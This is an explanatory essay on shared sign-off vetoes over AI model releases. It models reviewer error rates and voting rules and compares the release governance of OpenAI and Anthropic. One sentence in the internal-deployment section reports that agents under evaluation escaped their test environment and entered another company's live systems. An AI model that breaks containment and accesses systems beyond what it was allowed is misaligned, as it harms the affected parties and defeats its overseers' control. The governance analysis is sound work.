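# Three-way vetoes over AI model releases: how shared sign-off works, how it erodes, and what preserves it

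## What a three-way veto is

A three-way veto is a rule that an artificial intelligence (AI) model may be released only if the safety, product and engineering functions of the company that built it each approve. Any one of them can stop a release by refusing, even if the other two support it. Companies more often talk about sign-off, which means a recorded approval. A sign-off amounts to a veto only if the release cannot proceed without it.

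The idea is older than AI. Before a rocket launch, the controller polls every station, and any one of them can hold the launch by answering "no-go". Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) use the launch poll in *Who Can Say No?* to distinguish the power to stop something from weaker powers that are easily confused with it, such as recommending a stop or asking for a delay. None of the largest AI developers publishes a three-way veto in quite this form, though several have parts of one.

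### From the end of training to public release

Suppose a developer finishes training a language model called Heron in March. Engineers store its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The company must then decide whether to release Heron to its own staff, then whether to release it to a few chosen customers, and finally whether to release it to everyone.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before or without a public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, largely because a model that can do an AI researcher's job is so valuable to them. They also wrote that governance of this stage appeared to be absent. Safety could refuse at this point because its tests for dangerous capabilities are unfinished, or because Heron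 would act on company systems with an employee's permissions. Engineering could refuse because too many people would be able to copy the weights. Product has little reason to refuse, since no customer will see the model yet.

A rule that covers only public release doesn't cover what can go wrong at this stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents being evaluated at OpenAI escaped their test environment and got into another company's live systems.

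In May the company wants to give Heron to forty business customers as a limited preview. Several large developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. The framework defines thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. Safety would compare Heron's test results with these thresholds, and could refuse if the model has reached one and testers can still get round the safeguards. It might present its reasoning as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats safety cases as an input to the deployment decision, so someone must still decide. Product could refuse the preview because Heron is slower or more expensive than the model it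 replaces, and engineering could refuse because the company lacks the machines to run it reliably.

Public release comes in June. If Heron runs on the company's own servers, the company can still switch it off, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot recall those copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible choices like this exists only if someone can prevent the act beforehand.

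They also point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A reviewer who first sees Heron in June inherits all of those decisions. Refusing is also much harder in June than in March, although the formal power is the same. A refusal in March would inconvenience the staff for a few weeks, while one in June would mean missing a launch date that the sales team has promised to customers.

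Many refusals will be conditional. A party might ask to hold the model until the filter works, or to release it without the feature that lets it run code. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative measure of control is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything.

### What each function knows, and which mistake it fears

The company can err with Heron by releasing a model it should have held or by holding one it should have released. The three functions are not equally worried about these mistakes, which is the main argument for giving each of them a veto.

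Product managers know what customers want, what they will pay and what competitors are about to offer. They fear launching late. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs about the responsible use of generative AI. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and 37 per cent of survey respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to responsible use. Most of these people worked in ordinary firms that use generative AI or build it into products, so the finding applies to a frontier developer only by analogy. The analogy is fairly safe because getting products to customers is the core of a product manager's job.

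Engineers know how they built the model, what it depends on and how it fails under load. They worry about outages, data loss and emergency repairs. But companies also commonly hold engineering managers to delivery dates, so engineers aren't neutral between the other two functions. They have reason to refuse a release that will break, but also to approve one that will run smoothly and do harm.

Safety staff know the results of the dangerous-capability tests and how the safeguards fail. They fear a harmful release. Companies have trouble rewarding their work because success means that harm did not happen. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes the consequences at the time, drawing on 21 interviews with people working on AI ethics and related problems at technology and consulting firms. Product managers controlled the hours and the budget, and executives wanted numerical evidence.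 One former intern said his job was to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by adding friction to it, and that he never saw evidence that strong.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies and found more than 120 in which responsible-AI work often ranked below other AI development. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Most of the studies rely on interviews in which people describe their own workplaces, so they show that this complaint is common but not how often a low ranking led to a bad release. The review also reports improvement since about 2023, with more specialist jobs, formal policies and cross-functional oversight boards.

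The three functions' different knowledge and fears are useful only if each function does its own checking. Smith and colleagues found that some product managers, usually in larger and more specialised organisations, assumed other teams had dealt with the matter. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. Requiring three signatures can make this worse, since each signer can rely on the other two. How much a three-way veto lowers the chance of a wrong release depends heavily on whether the three judgements are independent.

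### Four arrangements that go by the name of sign-off

Suppose the product and engineering teams approve the release of a model called Heron, but the safety team does not. Under a binding veto, Heron is not released. The safety team does not have to persuade anyone, and the other teams can only fix the problem or wait.

Under a majority vote, Heron is released by two votes to one. Safety can then influence the decision only by persuading one of the other two, and both have reasons to want the launch.

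In an advisory review, the decision-maker reads the safety team's conclusion and may reject it. The safety team cannot hold the release on its own, even if its review is thorough and the decision-maker always follows it. Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), works this way. The testing team reports upward, and senior leadership reviews the safeguards evaluation "as part of a go/no-go decision".

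The weakest arrangement is consultation after the decision. The executives have already settled on a June release, and they ask the safety team for comments to complete the file. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of records in which the company logs a genuine objection after the fact. Such a record shows that somebody heard the dissent, but not that it could have changed anything.

All four can look the same on paper, with three names and three dates on a form. Telling them apart requires finding out what happened the last time someone refused.

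Even a binding veto can be overridden, bypassed or eroded. An override is an open decision by someone senior to proceed despite an objection, as when the chief executive reads safety's refusal and releases Heron anyway. If the rules allow this, safety has less than a full veto but more than an advisory role, because Heron stays unreleased until someone overrides the refusal, and everyone can see who did. In a bypass, the release never reaches the veto holder, or reaches them too late to stop it. For instance, the team might describe Heron as a minor update to a model that safety has already cleared. Erosion is a lasting loss of a veto's practical force, whether or not anyone changes the written rule, as when safety gets six weeks to test one model, three weeks for its successor and four days for the one after that.

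A veto can erode because authority has two parts. Formal authority is the right to decide under the rules. Real authority is actual influence over the decision, and it depends on information, time and standing. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a system changes faster than the people in charge can understand it and act, so they may keep formal authority but lose practical control. Smith and colleagues' interviews with product managers suggest a less extreme case. Earlier research had described product managers as gatekeepers who decide what ships, but those interviewed saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards set by more senior people.

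### A working three-way sign-off, without a safety seat

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, publishes its AI teams' working rules in its *AI Section Product Development Flow*. The late August 2026 version puts each team under a "trio" of a product manager, an engineering manager and a designer. The product manager owns the problem and the customer relationship, the engineering manager owns the delivery date and the technical strategy, and the designer owns the experience. Work can enter a milestone, the company's planning cycle, only when the trio has signed off on its "readiness", so this three-way veto applies to starting work rather than releasing it.

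Shipping follows a different rule, under which nothing goes to customers until the product manager confirms that it meets the company's quality bar and design has signed off. Engineering runs the development step, but the text includes no separate engineering approval at that point.

GitLab handles disagreements through a separate procedure designed for speed ("optimize for a decision, not consensus"). The team classifies each consequential decision as reversible or irreversible. A reversible decision ships with a notice to the relevant reviewers. For an irreversible one, the responsible person opens a 48-hour review window, or a three-day window if the decision involves legal questions, compliance, executive visibility or a large effect on users. After the three days, that person ships and records any remaining dissent. The same workflow therefore gives three parties a veto at the start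 and requires two approvals before shipping, but its reviews of irreversible decisions are advisory.

No one in the trio represents safety. The nearest equivalent is a security check outside the trio. Under GitLab's *Support for features in different stages of development*, a feature must have a completed security review before it becomes generally available. Teams also have to ask whether a given risk, if it appeared after launch, would make them declare an incident and push out an urgent fix. If so, the feature should not advance. But the executive group can override these blocks by approving a feature whose review is only partly complete, and it can also accept serious known vulnerabilities in writing.

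GitLab's rules suit what it ships, which is mostly software features that are built in small steps and that engineers can switch off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't switch the model off afterward. GitLab's example shows that a company can make shared sign-off routine, but it is little evidence of how well sign-off would hold up when the model is dangerous and the chief executive is impatient to release it.

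### How it differs from the three lines of defence

A three-way veto shares little more than the number three with the "three lines of defence", a widely used model for dividing up risk management that readers may know from banking or auditing. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out how AI companies could use the model. The first line is the operating managers, who provide the product and own its risks. The second is a risk function that supports them with expertise, monitors them and challenges what they do. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board independently of management.

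The three lines of defense have different tasks, and the framework does not give them equal votes on a release. Product and engineering would both sit in the first line. A safety team that tests and challenges would most resemble the second, but Schuett places legal and compliance staff there only if they have no decision power, and a veto gives the safety team that power. A three-way veto has no equivalent of internal audit, so a company could sensibly use both arrangements and ask its auditors whether the veto has ever stopped anything.

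In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, with 14,518 responses, 75 per cent said their organisation followed the older model, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. One criticism he reports is that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. This applies equally to a safety team with a veto.

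## How the voting rule changes the risk of a wrong release

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organizing fallible reviewers who accept or reject projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, even if another reviewer has already rejected the project. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones. A three-way veto works like a hierarchy in this sense, even if none of the three functions outranks the others.

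### Three independent judgements

Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer approves an unsafe model with probability 0.2 and objects to a safe one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the others' mistakes more likely.

A reviewer who decides alone releases 20 per cent of unsafe models and blocks 10 per cent of safe ones.

Under a majority vote, an unsafe model is released if two or three reviewers wrongly approve it. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of exactly two wrong approvals is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096. The chance of three is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the total is 0.104. The vote blocks a safe model if two or three reviewers wrongly object, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

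Under unanimity, an unsafe model is released only if all three reviewers miss the danger, which happens with probability 0.008. But a safe model also needs all three approvals, which it gets with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the rule blocks a safe model with probability 0.271.

| Rule | Share of unsafe models released | Share of safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three may approve | 0.488 | 0.001 |
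| One reviewer decides | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Majority of three | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| All three must approve | 0.008 | 0.271 |

A majority vote releases fewer unsafe models than a single reviewer and blocks fewer safe ones. Choosing between a majority vote and unanimity is harder, because unanimity releases far fewer unsafe models but blocks nearly ten times as many safe ones.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) derives the condition under which unanimity is the best rule. Unanimity and a two-of-three majority give different results only when exactly two of the three reviewers approve. The probability of this is 0.096 for an unsafe model and 0.243 for a safe one (3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If half the models that come up for review are unsafe, unanimity is better when a wrong release does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a wrong block (0.243 / 0.096). If only one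 in ten is unsafe, the threshold rises to about 23 times.

### What a wrong block costs

Blocking a safe model costs the company revenue and deprives customers of something useful. It may also be riskier than releasing the model, since the older model stays in service and may have worse safeguards.

Wrong blocks also affect how colleagues see the veto. If 100 of 1,000 models were unsafe, three independent reviewers would correctly block about 99 models and wrongly block about 244. Roughly seven in ten refusals would be mistaken, even with reviewers performing as well as the error rates allow. Anyone who wanted to weaken the rule could cite many of these mistakes, and a chief executive would have a reason to override it.

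Letting a team resubmit a refused model once, with all three reviewers judging it afresh, lowers the probability that a safe model is refused for good from 0.271 to 0.271² = 0.073. An unsafe model also gets two chances to pass, so the probability of a wrong release rises to 1 − 0.992² = 0.016. This is a good trade if the second review is as careful as the first, but a worse one if reviewers feel they have already used up their right to object.

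More reviewers would help too. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that enough fallible reviewers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly if their judgements were better than chance, but that cost prevents this. With the same error rates as before, a rule requiring four approvals out of five would release 0.7 per cent of unsafe models and block 8 per cent of safe ones, both lower than under the three-way veto. But the company would have to pay for two more independent reviews, and no single function could stop a release.

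### When reviewers rely on the same evidence

Most of the benefit of unanimity depends on the judgements being independent, an assumption Sah and Stiglitz state in a footnote. If safety writes one test report and the other two functions read it, an error in the report can mislead all three.

Suppose the reviewers rely entirely on the same report half the time, so that they are right or wrong together, and judge independently the other half. The chance of releasing an unsafe model is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, or 13 times the rate when they always judge independently. The company would do better to replace the veto with a majority vote among three independent reviewers, which releases unsafe models at the same 0.104 rate but blocks only 0.028 of safe models, compared with 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.271 = 0.186 under the veto.

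Even if the reviewers rely on the same report only one time in ten, they release 2.7 per cent of unsafe models, more than three times the rate when they always judge independently. Carelessness does less damage when the reviewers' errors are independent. Each reviewer would have to approve nearly 59 per cent of unsafe models before the three together released as many as one reviewer who approves 20 per cent.

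Shared evidence also makes the approvals less informative. If a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before review, three independent approvals reduce the chance that it is unsafe to about 1 per cent. If the reviewers share a report half the time, three approvals reduce it only to 11 per cent, compared with 18 per cent after a single approval.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) quotes the abstract of an article on the same problem in juries. Beyond some point, further votes to convict add almost no evidence of guilt, because strong consensus makes it more likely that jurors followed one another. A dissenting vote shows that they did not, so it can make the other votes more informative. With the error rates used here, independent reviewers would disagree on 27 per cent of safe models and 48 per cent of unsafe ones, so a company whose records show a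 long run of releases without any disagreement should worry that its reviewers are following one another.

The company also loses the benefit of three reviewers if product and engineering always approve. It then depends on safety's review alone, and the chance of a wrong release returns to 0.2.

The company does only slightly better if product and engineering review the model properly but look for something other than danger. Suppose each refuses one model in ten because of price or reliability, whether or not the model is safe. The company then releases 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 of unsafe models and still blocks 0.271 of safe ones. Those refusals may make commercial sense, but they add little protection against a dangerous release. A real three-way veto may work more like this than like a review by three equally informed safety reviewers.

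### Why a reviewer might drop an objection

Reviewers with independent evidence may still not vote according to it, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued about juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). A jury that must be unanimous to convict is like a company that needs unanimous approval to release a model, and convicting an innocent person is like releasing an unsafe model.

A reviewer's vote changes the outcome only if the other two approve, because a single objection is enough for the company to hold the model. So she has reason to ask what she would believe if she knew that both had approved.

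Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and a voter's own evidence suggests that the model under review is unsafe. Unsafe models produce such evidence with probability 0.8, and safe ones with probability 0.1. Based on her evidence alone, the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89, so she would object.

Now she assumes that the other two have approved, each voting honestly on their own evidence. They would both approve an unsafe model with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and a safe one with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The chance that the model is unsafe falls to (0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.81) = 0.032 / 0.113, or about 0.28. If she thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, she should approve, and nobody learns what she found.

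The other reviewers can reason in the same way. But if everyone always dropped their objections, an approval would carry no information, and her estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe would return to 0.89. An equilibrium, in which no reviewer could do better by changing her behaviour alone, lies between always and never dropping objections. If releasing an unsafe model and blocking a safe one are equally bad, each reviewer in this equilibrium approves about 15 per cent of the time when her evidence is bad. That raises each reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model from 0.2 to 0.324, and the chance that all three approve it from 0.008 to 0.324³ = 0.034. The company still blocks 23 per cent of safe models.

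The argument is weaker if the reviewer is more worried about a wrong release. At a probability of 0.28, she should still object if she thinks a wrong release is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a wrong block. Unanimity becomes better than a majority vote at the same ratio, because both calculations concern a model with two favourable reports and one bad one. So if a company is right to require unanimity, and its reviewers weigh the costs as it does, they have no reason to hide their objections. The temptation to hide them is greatest for someone who minds delay more than the company does, which describes a product manager with a launch date better than a safety researcher.

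The theory has some experimental support. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports on groups of three or six people who decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained these individual votes well but was less accurate about the groups' decisions.

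### Whether discussion solves the problem

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replied that the earlier theory left out two features of real juries: jurors can communicate before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree may produce a mistrial. For each feature, Coughlan identified conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. In those equilibria, unanimity performs better than any other rule. The *American Political Science Review* published a version of the paper in 2000.

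Discussion helps because the reviewers no longer have to guess what the others found. If all three describe their evidence, they can all see that two reports are good and one is bad, and decide together what to do. The closest thing to a mistrial at an AI company is a refusal that sends the model back for another review. A mistaken objection then delays the release by a few weeks instead of preventing it, so a reviewer risks less by reporting what she found.

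But people have to be willing to share their evidence. Suppose product has the only bad report. Product thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so it would release a model with a 0.28 chance of being unsafe. Safety thinks a wrong release is ten times as bad, so it would refuse. Safety will block the release if product discloses its report, but the release will go ahead if product claims to have found nothing wrong. If safety or engineering had a bad report too, safety would object without product's help, provided engineering was honest about its own evidence. Product therefore gains nothing by disclosing its report in either case.

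Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) proved a much more general result in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*. Under unanimity, members can be relied on to share everything they know in debate only if they all know that their preferences are identical, and know that the others know it too. A company with a three-way veto is unlikely to meet this condition, because the people in its three functions fear different mistakes. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

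The problem is smaller if reviewers can check one another's evidence. The safety team cannot easily test a product manager's claim to have no concerns, but it can ask for the logs of customer trials. That request is hard to ignore because the team can veto the release until it has read them.

### Whether three reviewers do less work

Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studied a committee of identical members who put effort into gathering information and then vote. All members benefit from what one member learns, but only that member does the work, so members gather too little. Persico found that requiring unanimity to change the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough.

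With the earlier figures, if product approves without looking while the others review honestly, the chance of releasing an unsafe model under a three-way veto rises from 0.008 to 0.04, so product's review prevents about 3 wrong releases for every 100 unsafe models. Under a majority vote, the same review would prevent about 26, because product would decide the outcome whenever the other two reviewers disagreed, which happens much more often than both missing the danger. A three-way veto therefore gives a busy product manager a better excuse to skip the review, but if all three reviewers use that excuse, the company releases every unsafe model.

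Sah and Stiglitz also found that when reviewers choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy are more lenient than those in a polyarchy, because each knows that someone else is checking the project. Once they allowed for this, they could no longer be sure that a hierarchy would reject more bad projects than a polyarchy.

Different aims may make people work harder, even though they make discussion less candid. *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao, 2018) found that a more polarised committee acquires more information under a given voting rule. The best committee in its analysis requires unanimity. One member leans moderately towards one decision and has the decisive vote, while the others lean strongly the other way and provide information. At an AI company, product and engineering, both eager to release, might have to gather enough evidence to persuade a moderately cautious safety team. Their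 evidence could be very useful even though their approvals would add little.

### Why more vetoes usually favour the status quo

Most of these calculations concern people who make mistakes, while the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of "veto players" concerns people who want different things. Veto players are the people or bodies that must agree to a change, and the theory predicts that adding more of them usually makes the status quo harder to change.

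Product would prefer some release plans to keeping the current model. Giving engineering a veto rules out any of those plans that engineering likes less than the current model, and giving safety a veto may rule out more. Adding a veto never adds a plan to those that can pass, and it rules out nothing if the new veto holder would accept every plan the others accept. So if engineering has the same delivery targets as product and judges releases by them, its veto changes very little.

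Requiring all three functions to agree before a model is released or withdrawn favors the status quo. Before release, this is the cautious option because the model stays off the market unless all three approve it. After release, the same rule lets product alone keep the model on the market by refusing to withdraw it. A cautious company would want a release to need all three approvals but a withdrawal to need only one function's objection to the model.

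The default when a reviewer doesn't reply also matters. Sah and Stiglitz point out that requiring every reviewer to approve is equivalent to letting a project proceed unless someone vetoes it, as long as coordination costs nothing. In practice, messages get lost and people go on holiday. A missing reply then holds up the release if the rule requires everyone's approval, but lets it go ahead if the rule requires an objection to stop it.

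More vetoes can make approval easier. *Consensus Building* analyses a sponsor trying to persuade a group, and finds that adding veto holders may help the sponsor even when every member starts out reluctant. The sponsor can also benefit from leaving each member unsure whether the others already support the proposal. A product lead might do something similar by visiting each reviewer separately and hinting that the other two support the release.

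### Which assumptions fail for AI releases

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, because tests for dangerous capabilities require specialist staff and a company is likely to run only one set.

In their analysis of committees, Sah and Stiglitz also assume that reviewers are equally able and have the same objectives. The three functions at an AI company differ in both respects, so the 0.008 figure fits three safety experts working separately much better than it fits a safety expert, a product manager and an engineer.

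The analysis divides projects into good and bad ones with known average gains and losses. But an AI model may be safe enough for forty business customers and dangerous once anyone can download its weights. The harm from a mistake also varies. The case for unanimity is strong when a release that the company could not undo could help someone build a weapon, and weaker for a small update that engineers can switch off the same day.

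The company also has no good way to measure its error rates. Even if three reviewers let through only one unsafe model in 125, a company that releases a few models a year could not confirm this from its own record, because its models and tests would change long before it had enough cases.

A veto at one company does not control what other companies release. Sah and Stiglitz note that large firms often behave towards one another like a polyarchy, even though each is internally more like a hierarchy. Suppose five companies each build a model with the same dangerous capability, and each uses a three-way veto. If all the reviewers judge independently, the chance that at least one company releases its model is 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 4 per cent. If the reviewers within each company rely on the same report half the time, the chance is 1 − 0.896⁵, or about 42 per cent.

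## Who decides on releases at the largest AI developers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its safety, product and engineering functions equal vetoes over a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides and can reject the advice of an internal safety group. Under the policy Anthropic used until February 2026, two executives decided together, one of whom was responsible for the policy. The version that replaced it requires board approval in certain cases.

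### How a model moves through OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's decision rules are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025). Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and refers to an appendix of the older document for details of who decides on deployment. In its announcement of the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

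OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model's biological and chemical capability is High if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. It handles lesser harms elsewhere, so the framework would be of little help to a safety team worried that a model flatters unhappy users.

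Suppose OpenAI had built Heron, the model in the earlier examples. Staff would first run automated tests that approximate the dangerous capabilities and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several functions. The group can conclude that Heron has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model. The group considers the test scores but is not bound by them, because OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment".

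Suppose the group concludes that Heron is High in biology. Staff then prepare a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while mitigating the severe risks. For Heron, the group might recommend giving access only to laboratories OpenAI has vetted.

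The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That one person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to release the model. The chief executive could restrict Heron as the group proposes or release it to everyone.

The framework also explicitly allows the chief executive to decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". A release can therefore go ahead even if the group is slow to reply or keeps asking for more tests, whereas in a three-way veto a missing approval would hold it up.

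One rule appears to bind the chief executive: a High model must have sufficient safeguards before release. But the chief executive also makes the final judgement on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and nobody else in management can overrule that judgement. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

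### What the Safety Advisory Group controls

The group's review of a release is advisory, but earlier in the process the group itself approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It can also ask for more evidence or an independent expert opinion.

The group's most useful power may be its final say on whether the framework covers a model or update when this is unclear. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and major changes to an existing one, such as publishing its weights or letting customers train it further. It also covers a smaller update if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A product team therefore couldn't avoid review just by calling Heron a minor update, at least if someone brought the question to the group.

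The group is less independent than these powers suggest. The chief executive or a designate appoints its members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may then reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so its formal advice can be the view of one person whom the chief executive chose. A member who objects to several launches in a year depends on the same chief executive for reappointment. OpenAI says the terms are meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives, which is a sensible aim, but a longer fixed term would serve it too.

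The chief executive also has the final say over changes to the framework. The group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as any other recommendation.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, recommends removing leadership's ability to override the group. That would formally turn an advisory review into a binding veto, but the practical effect would depend on who appointed the group's members. If the chief executive still appointed them, he or she could replace members who refused too often.

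### Whether anyone would learn of an override

If the chief executive released Heron to everyone against the group's advice, there should be a record of that advice, because OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information, so they could find out that the group had proposed a narrower release.

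Outsiders have weaker rights. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each category, its reasoning for the decision and any other decisive context, though it may redact or summarise these disclosures. The framework does not explicitly require OpenAI to disclose that leadership rejected a recommendation. A candid account of its reasoning would mention the rejection, but OpenAI could also describe the safeguards, explain why it considers them sufficient and leave out the disagreement.

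OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. However, it does not have to announce that its chief executive has overruled its own safety advisers.

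The 2026 document adds a written justification. OpenAI commits not to deploy a covered model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and to document why it finds the risks acceptable. The justification draws on the advisory group's recommendations and must include foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. After an override, someone at OpenAI would therefore have to explain in writing why Heron was safe enough despite the group's advice. That makes an override a little more awkward and leaves a record for later investigators.

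*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A chief executive's decision to reject the group's advice would be hard to call a violation on its own, because the framework grants that power.

### A required review, with an optional advisory group

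OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company handles a model during research, during internal deployment and after public release. A model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. But the Safety Advisory Group's role sounds looser than in the 2025 framework, because determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

"May" makes consulting the group optional, and "with" suggests a discussion rather than an approval. The 2025 framework was firmer because it made the group responsible for reviewing the relevant reports for every deployment within its scope.

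The wording of the November account fits two readings. The group may still review every covered deployment, as before, because the account covers stages well before release, and many determinations at those stages may never have needed the group's attention. Or OpenAI may now send the group only selected cases. That would give whoever selects them a good deal of influence, because the group cannot object to a model it does not see.

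In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should also be required earlier, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour.) The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Refusing to proceed would be easier during training than just before launch. But the requirement only adds paperwork unless someone has the power to stop the run if the documentation is poor.

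### Two decision-makers at Anthropic

Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, staff wrote a Capability Report when they believed a model was far enough below the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The report explained why they believed this and made recommendations about deployment. It went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision.

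Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and to having a process for staff to report possible breaches to the officer anonymously.

OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of this shared decision, because its advisory group only advises the person who decides. Anthropic's officer shared the decision with the chief executive, and if both had to agree, each had a veto. With the error rates used earlier, one reviewer releases 20 per cent of unsafe models, and two independent reviewers who must both approve release 0.2² = 4 per cent. They also block 19 per cent of safe models instead of 10. But Anthropic's two executives received the same Capability Report. If they relied on it entirely half the time, and so made the same errors, and judged independently the other half, they would release 0.5 ×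 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12 per cent of unsafe models, which is better than one reviewer but much worse than two independent ones.

According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief technology officer. A technical co-founder has the standing to disagree with a chief executive and can understand the test results without help, but he also has a stake in the models whose release he might have to refuse. In a three-way veto, different people would hold the safety and engineering seats. Anthropic gave the safety role to senior scientific and technical leaders, which probably increased its real authority and reduced its independence.

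### What Anthropic's board must approve

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.3 followed on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy centres on Risk Reports, which assess risk across all the company's deployed models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the reports also give the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment. In them, Anthropic can say that it considers the risk from the industry as a whole unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

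Some decisions to proceed may rest partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already create. GovAI reports that in those cases both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

This is the same kind of reasoning for which OpenAI requires a public acknowledgement. Both companies seem to have recognised that "others are doing it anyway" is a tempting argument, and both require an extra step when they rely on it. Anthropic's step is harder to skip unnoticed, because if its board does nothing, the report lacks an approval that the policy requires. If OpenAI's board does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. However, Anthropic's board and trust approve a report, which can cover several models, rather than the release of one model. The requirement also applies only if Anthropic acknowledges that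 it is relying on marginal risk.

An independent third party must review the report if the company deems it significantly redacted and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar. Since version 3.2, the trust can also request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers. External reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning, but reviewing a report does not let them stop a release.

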